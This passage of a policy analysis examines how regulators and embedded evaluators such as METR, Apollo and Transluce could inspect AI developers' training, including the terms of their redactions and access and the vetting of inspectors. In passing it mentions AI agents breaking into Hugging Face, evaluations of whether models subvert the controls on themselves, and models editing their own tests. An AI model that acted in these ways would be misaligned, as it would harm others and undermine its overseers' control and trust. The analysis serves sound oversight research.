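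Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, distinguishes xAI's two takings claims. The bolder one is that the law appropriates xAI's property outright, which Hattingh believes nobody has ever successfully argued for trade secrets. The other would require the court to weigh the economic damage, the law's public purpose and whether xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested. Hattingh doubts that a summary would reveal much, since a company can disclose that it filters its data without explaining how. But he considers California's position weaker for models released before the law passed, because their developers can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of the market.

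In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's training-data disclosure law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains, but found that xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win.

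An appeals panel heard the case on 18 November and seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the panel had not ruled by 28 November and that the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a decision for California would leave the takings claim unresolved.

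AB 2013 requires publication, but a recipe inspection could keep the details inside a government office. Hattingh acknowledges that disclosure to regulators alone might satisfy some of the public interest in training data. That would make a confidential inspection of Brackwater easier to defend than a duty to publish its environments.

### Redactions and audits under state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) that include specific rules on trade secrets. None of these laws routinely requires developers to submit a list of RL environments, but they show how legislatures divide access among the public, officials and auditors.

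California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on new models. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the hidden text for five years.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office must limit access to staff who specifically need the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. That exemption also covers incident reports and certain employee reports, but not every document a regulator might obtain. If California acquired Brackwater's environment list in an investigation, the company would need to rely on a more general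 exemption.

Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents, which can cause problems when a developer holds other companies' secrets. Brackwater might license some of its environments from a supplier under a confidentiality agreement. A demand from the state could then force Brackwater to break either the law or the contract, unless the contract allowed legally required disclosure.

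New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It permits redactions for much the same reasons as SB 53 and imposes similar duties to justify them and keep records, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts required, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

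Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. A developer can restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality terms, and require auditors to work on its premises.

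The auditor's report then goes to the developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends that copy to the state. Officials can request the report, but only with redactions. An Illinois auditor could therefore read Brackwater's environment list, if the audit required it, while the attorney general would see any passages about it blacked out. This limits leaks from government, but the state must rely on an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. The law tries to reduce that conflict of interest by forbidding financial interests between the two and payments that depend on the audit's result.

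### Where the protection runs out

Confidentiality rules are weaker when information moves from one authority to another. Officials in California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their legislatures and to the federal government. They must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets, but neither law requires them to get the developer's consent. If such a report described Brackwater's environments, FOIA would govern the federal copy, because a state exemption does not bind a federal agency.

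The last paragraph of Article 78 of the AI Act also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, provided an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Brackwater might trust the Commission but not every government the Commission shares files with, especially if one of them has close ties to a foreign competitor.

Legislatures can obtain information that agencies must keep from the public. FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A committee could demand Brackwater's list and agree to keep it confidential. But if a member read part of it aloud at a hearing, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would protect the member from a lawsuit.

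Brackwater might also have to defend itself in court using the environments it wanted to hide. Judges can seal documents and restrict who reads them, but American courts presume that the records behind their decisions are public. The company would have to show why each sensitive part should stay secret, and the published judgment might still reveal something about its training.

Private auditors generally fall outside public-records laws, so a journalist cannot use FOIA to obtain an auditor's own notes. SB 315 also exempts those notes from disclosure if they reach the state. However, the Trade Secrets Act mainly covers federal officers and employees, and SB 315's fines apply to developers. If an auditor leaked the list, Brackwater would have to rely mostly on its contract with the auditor and ordinary trade-secret law.

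Remedies against governments are uncertain too. In 2005, a federal appeals court allowed Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals to pursue a claim that the Food and Drug Administration had posted the company's manufacturing secrets on the agency's website, but the company still had to prove its claim. In the EU, Brackwater could seek damages if officials had committed a sufficiently serious breach of the law, but it would need to show that the leak caused actual loss.

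Showing that connection could be difficult, because a rival that built similar environments six months after a leak could say that its own engineers had thought of them. Even a successful lawsuit would not make the information secret again, and neither SB 53 nor SB 315 sets up a compensation scheme for developers whose secrets leak from government files.

### How much secrecy the law should allow

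Developers may also invoke trade secrets to avoid accountability, as Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. The state laws make this fairly easy, since the developer decides what to redact before the public or, in Illinois, the state sees the document. The *Argus Leader* test also favors companies because it depends partly on how they treat their own information. Brackwater could make a routine document look more like a secret by restricting access to it.

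Supporters of narrower protection argue that industries often exaggerate the harm from disclosure. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, cite food companies that resisted nutrition labels and drug companies that resisted safety disclosures. They also point out that outside researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset because they could inspect it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that a few large companies control what the public knows about how their AI systems work.

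These are good reasons to publish summaries of training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have already done so under AB 2013, which weakens the claim that such summaries ruin a company. They are weaker reasons to publish complete RL environments, since an inspector can tell whether Brackwater used agentic RL without making the files public.

The case for broad protection is strongest for reusable files like these, because publication can't be undone. A developer that expects leaks also has a reason to keep fewer records or answer requests as narrowly as it can, which would make inspections less reliable. Both are reasons to keep secrets from the public, but they don't justify letting the developer decide what the inspector may see.

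A law could protect the environments from publication while letting the regulator review the unredacted text and overrule unjustified redactions. The regulator could check a random sample of the redactions instead of all of them. If a tenth of Brackwater's redactions were unjustified, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of those.

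## Outside evaluators with confidential access

A regulator can overrule an unjustified redaction only if someone working for it knows enough to recognise one. AI developers have begun to give private evaluators access to confidential material, under contracts rather than statutes. Some evaluators read an unredacted company report and publish an opinion on it. Others, called embedded evaluators, work inside the developer and use its internal systems. They have mostly assessed how dangerous a company's models are, and nobody appears to have used them to enforce a training rule. But someone inspecting training recipes would have to settle the same questions about what they may see and publish.

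### Reviewing a report and its redactions

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. Anthropic writes a report arguing that a particular risk is low and marks the passages it wants to keep from the public. METR reads the full text, questions the company and publishes a review that can cover both the argument and the redactions. This gives readers of the public version an opinion from someone who has read the redacted passages.

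For the first review, of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR had access to interviews, written answers, and both redacted and unredacted drafts. Having both versions let the reviewers see exactly what would be withheld from the public. However, the process relied on Anthropic's good faith, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game them.

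A company can also change a report after the reviewer has read it. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had versions dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, so METR reviewed both and explained how its two reviews differed. METR (2026) also promised a new review if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinion. If Brackwater's account of its recipe went through the same process, the company could not quietly add a training stage afterwards and keep citing a favourable review.

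METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The reviewers of that second report read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists this material and tries to flag each conclusion that depends on non-public evidence. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave other non-public evidence out of the report altogether.

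Comparing the full report with the public version won't reveal a training stage that is missing from both, which is a serious gap for anyone checking a recipe. A redaction is visible, so a reviewer can ask what it covers. If Brackwater's report lists four training stages and blacks out the third, the reviewer will read the third in the full text. But if Brackwater ran a fifth stage and never mentioned it, neither version will show the omission, even if every redaction is fair.

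METR gathered more of its own evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

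METR designed the exercise to examine companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for product releases. An inspector of Brackwater would want the same schedule, since the company could break the rule by training an agent that it never sold. She would be less happy with the approval step, which lets a company keep a damaging fact from being published by classing it as non-public, even if the evaluator writes all of the conclusions.

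### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Donald Trump has called "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) points out, the Accord does not specify how they should carry out their reviews, so a company could honour it while giving them very little access.

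Anthropic announced its own terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute a redaction in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

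Accounts of the architecture rule differ slightly. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, lists "certain model architecture details" as grounds for redaction. On that reading, METR could see some of those details but not publish them.

Anthropic's stated reason for the arrangement is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that information on the public's behalf and report their evidence and reasoning.

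METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- Evaluators at the third level have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those at the second.

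SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the first level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Starting with a small job is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives an evaluator who hopes to move up a level a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

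Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits the working conditions better than the balance of power, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors.

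On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it described as a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

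METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader power than the "narrowly defined" redactions it announced in October. The assessment may have had separate terms. Either way, readers have to check the redaction rights for each publication instead of relying on the general announcement.

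### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to an older OpenAI page on external testing. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations that would work with its internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets out protocols that cover, among other things, a secure on-site environment, conversations with staff, cooling-off periods and publication.

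ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive model checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, and training and evaluation data. They may also see monitoring systems and technical documents and talk to the researchers responsible. That list covers most of what Brackwater's inspector would ask for, but the individual agreements are narrower.

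Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. One of Apollo's four questions is whether training gave a model an incentive to do this. This is the closest any of the four agreements comes to a recipe inspection, because the evaluator has to work out which behaviour the training rewarded. OpenAI has promised Apollo selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes made during training.

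METR's first assignment covers misbehaviour in a single run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Under the terms, which the newsletter writer Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can sample relevant checkpoints, rollouts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

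Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. Transluce is unusually open about the conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

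Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its researchers will analyse models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's staff fix problems, and will publish some findings. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

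OpenAI can restrict what these evaluators learn in several ways. It can withhold information from Apollo on the grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, the team must bring in OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

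Other terms limit what the evaluators can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it heard from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

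Transluce accepts similar redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is separate from OpenAI's management but still part of its governance. The committee also hears disputes that OpenAI's executives fail to settle.

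### The dispute over publication

Both companies had sought tighter control than these terms give them. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's position had shifted in some of its talks.

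The companies worried that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. At least one existing contract, seen by Reuters, forbids evaluators to publish confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

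OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay protects the public when the problem is a security flaw that outsiders could exploit. It is harder to justify for a breach of a training rule, since a company cannot go back and train the model differently. Brackwater could use the time to withdraw the model, but it could also keep selling it.

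Critics say the companies hold too much power over the people who evaluate them. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

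An investigation earlier in 2026 supports her point. After agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI's offices to study the incident. The work was supposed to take two days but took six, over three trips. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps.

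OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood also adjusted its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. No contract required that restraint, so better publication clauses alone would not remove it.

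Critics also said the November agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

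OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whom Zvi quotes, called the METR assignment extremely narrow but the collaborations a reasonable first step. That seems fair for a voluntary pilot. A regulator could not accept the same terms for an inspection, because she would need to reach a verdict even if the developer preferred that she didn't.

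### How much access each evaluator has

Evaluation researchers often divide outside access into three levels. With black-box access, the lowest level, the evaluator can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but receives minimal information about it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can also examine some of the model's internal workings and receives substantial information about it. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all of the internals and receives comprehensive information about how the developer built and uses the model.

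Few of the arrangements fit neatly into one level. METR has nearly comprehensive information at Anthropic but may not see the architecture. Goodfire can study a model's internals in detail while learning little about the company's decisions. The table lists the terms that matter most for checking a recipe.

| Evaluator | Access relevant to training | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the text |
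| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk teams, without architecture | Redactions that METR may dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, training data and intervention records | Redactions, and restrictions on using staff conversations |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and rollouts from one RL run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected tests and transcripts of earlier runs | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
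| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training runs | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

The three-level scheme combines access to the model with information about it, and Brackwater's case requires much more information than access. An inspector who had every weight of the coding assistant could still be unable to tell which rewards shaped them, but she might settle the case without running the model if she had the stage list, environments and reward functions. A law that guaranteed inspectors only "white-box access" could therefore give them the weights, Brackwater's most valuable file, without the evidence they needed.

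### Would these terms settle Brackwater's case?

Suppose Brackwater trained its assistant with a banned agentic stage and left that stage out of its official list. It also split long repair jobs into single-output problems so that the logs would look lawful.

A reviewer who only reads the company's unredacted report would probably miss this. She could notice a contradiction, such as an assistant that handles long tasks better than its declared training would suggest, and ask about it. But she would have no files to check Brackwater's answer against, so she could miss a consistent lie.

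METR's terms at Anthropic would give her a much better chance. She could follow the training code from one stage to the next, read the reward functions and compare the declared stages with the company's records of chip use. She could also ask engineers what they had worked on. Her access would match that of the developer's risk team, so all this assumes that the team can open those files. A company could keep her from seeing the training code, without violating the wording of the agreement, by denying its own risk team access to it.

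The ban on seeing the architecture would do little harm here, because the verdict does not depend on the architecture. The ban would matter only if the inspector wanted to repeat part of the training run to confirm Brackwater's account.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI would be less suitable, even though rollouts are excellent evidence. An evaluator of misbehaviour can learn a lot from the largest run, but an inspector has to know that she has been shown every run. If 1% of the rollouts in a run were openly agentic, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if Brackwater kept the agentic stage in another run, she would find none, however many rollouts she read.

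The split-up repair jobs would be another difficulty, because only the reward function would reveal them. OpenAI's general description of evaluator access includes source code, but the published terms for METR's assignment list checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that independent experiments would ideally include access to training code comparable to an employee's.

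Any agreement that lets the developer withhold material for "IP protection" would fail more directly, because Brackwater could honestly cite that reason for refusing to show its environments and reward functions. The evaluator could then report only that she had been unable to reach a conclusion.

An engineer might tip her off. Under Apollo's terms she could not publish the tip unless the company confirmed it or she found independent evidence, such as a record of the hidden stage. This rule protects the company from rumours, and it would do little harm if she had full access to the logs. Without that access, Brackwater could suppress the allegation by declining to confirm it, although she could say that the company had declined.

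Redactions in the published report would matter less for Brackwater's rule than for a general risk assessment. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November report had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not judge whether METR had weighed it well. An inspector has less to interpret when checking whether a reward depends on a sequence of actions. If the public trusts the inspector, a one-line verdict with the environments blacked out may be enough.

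The regulator should not have to rely on the one-line verdict. OpenAI sends Transluce's unredacted findings to a committee of its own foundation. A law for Brackwater could require the inspector's unredacted findings to go to the regulator instead, or at least let a second inspector examine the evidence if the company disputes the result. Every additional reader raises the chance of a leak, so the law would have to limit the number of readers.

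Labour is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Apollo's pilot amounts to 24 person-months of work. At an invented rate of $25,000 per person-month, a similar inspection of Brackwater would cost $600,000, plus the cost of its engineers' time answering questions. That is less than the $2 million expected loss from a leak in the earlier example. A yes-or-no check of one rule might also take far less time than Apollo's four questions.

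Employee-like access could work for Brackwater with a few changes. Every training run would have to be in scope, and the inspector would need the right to see the reward code and choose whom she interviewed. The law would also have to give the company a reason to cooperate. It could forbid Brackwater to sell the assistant until an inspector had reached a verdict, so the company would lose sales if it withheld the reward functions as intellectual property.

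## Vetting, liability and job moves of inspectors

An inspector with an employee's access can leak as much as an employee can. Safeguards include background checks before she sees anything and limits on where she may work after she leaves. She could also help the company under inspection, Brackwater, by telling it how the regulator plans to check it.

### Choosing the inspector

A background check can reveal false credentials, heavy debts or an undisclosed job with a competitor. Governments use a more thorough version, the security clearance, for state secrets. METR runs background and reference checks when it hires. These checks cover only the past, so they can't identify someone who will later become resentful or short of money.

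Conflict-of-interest rules cover ties that are legal but might tempt an inspector, such as shares in a rival or a spouse who works there. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators disclose their financial, professional and personal ties, as auditing firms must. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests listing these ties in a public register.

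Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few inspectors. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

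*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks instead of leading audits. A former engineer from a rival could confirm that one of Brackwater's reward functions scores only one output, without seeing the rest of the library. But she would be better able than most people to use whatever she did see.

Brackwater should not choose its own inspector, but it could have a limited right to object. The International Atomic Energy Agency already needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends there, partly to protect industrial secrets, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A law could limit Brackwater to two objections, for example, so that it couldn't keep rejecting inspectors until it got a lenient one.

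### Code names, compartments and logs

METR holds secrets from several competing developers, so it has to keep some of them from its own staff. In February 2026 it outlined its methods in *How We Protect Confidential Information*. METR uses six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and labels documents and Slack channels with them so that nobody has to rely on memory. At the strictest level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model know what it can do, when the tests will happen and which company made it.

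Those researchers call the model by an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only they can prompt the model or read its answers, and they work in a secret copy of METR's usual code. A colleague who is evaluating a competitor's model is therefore unlikely to learn about this one by accident.

New METR staff practise answering sensitive questions in one-to-one training. They are also warned about less obvious slips, such as naming a project in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room. Staff can reveal which model METR has access to even by confirming which ones it doesn't, because an outsider who asks about enough models can work out the answer. Staff keep a log of slips and near misses and review what went wrong.

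METR also limits most services to approved devices, lets staff share documents externally only if they have explicitly marked them for sharing, and monitors its logs for unauthorised access. Brackwater could also keep its files on its own machines. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar practice in American patent cases, where reviewers read the other side's source code on secured computers and cannot remove copies, and every inspection is logged.

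If the company under investigation can read the inspector's access logs, it could guess what she suspects. Brackwater might notice, for example, that she had opened the same reward function five times, and prepare its engineers for her questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that excessive control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine her independence. The regulator could keep the log instead and show it to Brackwater only after the verdict, or earlier if there were signs of a leak.

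METR's outline omits the number of slips in its log, so outsiders cannot judge how well staff follow the rules. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### What an inspector remembers

None of these measures can make an inspector forget what she has read. If she studies Brackwater's stage list on a locked-down laptop, she can still write it out from memory at home. She might also use a secret without intending to. If she has seen a clever check against cheating, she will probably remember it when she next designs a reward function, and may believe she thought of it herself.

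An inspector could memorise the order of the training stages and a few settings, but these lose most of their value within months. The training environments stay useful for longer, but she could not memorise thousands of them. Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo Research, argue that training data of this kind is mainly a concern when a developer shares it in bulk, so showing evaluators a sample poses relatively little risk.

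Controls on copying therefore protect most of the environments' value, and a delay before the inspector can join a rival protects most of what she could memorise. Short ideas that stay useful are the exception. For example, a trick for catching a model that edits its own tests might take one sentence to explain and still work two years later.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Secrets can also reach an evaluator without the company's permission. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), they were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street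 Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. The three dismissed researchers published a letter denying they were the source of an article in The Information about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), they argued that the sudden dismissals could discourage remaining staff from raising safety concerns.

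OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In its statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations.

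Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three employees shared and with whom. Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* notes that OpenAI had not named the recipient or said whether the material included customer information. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns allows staff to approach outside authorities, including regulators, police and legislators, without telling the company first. A private evaluator does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

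A Brackwater engineer who told an inspector about a hidden agentic stage could face the same accusation. American trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected legal violation to a government official or a lawyer, but it is less clear whether this protection would cover a report to a private inspector. If the law relied on private inspectors, it would have to protect reports made to them as well. Otherwise engineers would have good reason to stay silent, and the inspector would lose one of her best chances of learning about a stage missing from the official list.

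### How KPMG got its inspector's plans

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the largest US accounting firms every year by examining a selection of their audits. It keeps the selection secret until shortly before each inspection so that a firm cannot improve its paperwork in advance.

KPMG was one of those firms. The PCAOB found nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2013 deficient, according to *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), an announcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. KPMG began recruiting PCAOB staff. The SEC alleged that one of them, Brian Sweet, downloaded confidential inspection material before he left for KPMG in 2015, and then got more through Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector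 who later joined him there.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, summarises the evidence at the later trial in *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud* (2019). Sweet gave KPMG's head of audit quality, David Middendorf, the list of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the regulator, gave Holder some of that year's selections. Middendorf, Sweet and others then secretly re-reviewed the selected audits and gave the partners responsible for them a false explanation.

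In January 2017, after the PCAOB passed him over for promotion, Wada took a preliminary list of audits to be inspected that year. He called it the "grocery list" in a voicemail to Holder and sent her his CV. He shared the final list in February. The scheme came to light when a KPMG partner learned from Sweet that one of her audits was on the list and reported it.

Prosecutors and the SEC charged six people in January 2018. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in March 2019, and the other four pleaded guilty. Wada received nine months in prison that October, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*. KPMG admitted the facts and agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). In April 2022 the PCAOB fined Scott Marcello, KPMG's former vice chair of audit,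 $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved (PCAOB, 2022).

In August 2023, prosecutors moved to drop the criminal charges against Middendorf and Wada. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) traces this to a 2022 appeals court decision in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, which held that leaked plans for government regulation were not "property" under the wire-fraud law. Prosecutors concluded that the same reasoning applied to the PCAOB's inspection plans.

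The appeals court sent their case back for dismissal that December. On 8 March 2024, Holder became the last of the six to have her conviction overturned, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). By then the United States had deported one defendant, David Britt, because of his guilty plea. Most of the six had lost or surrendered their accounting licences, and all were barred from appearing before the SEC.

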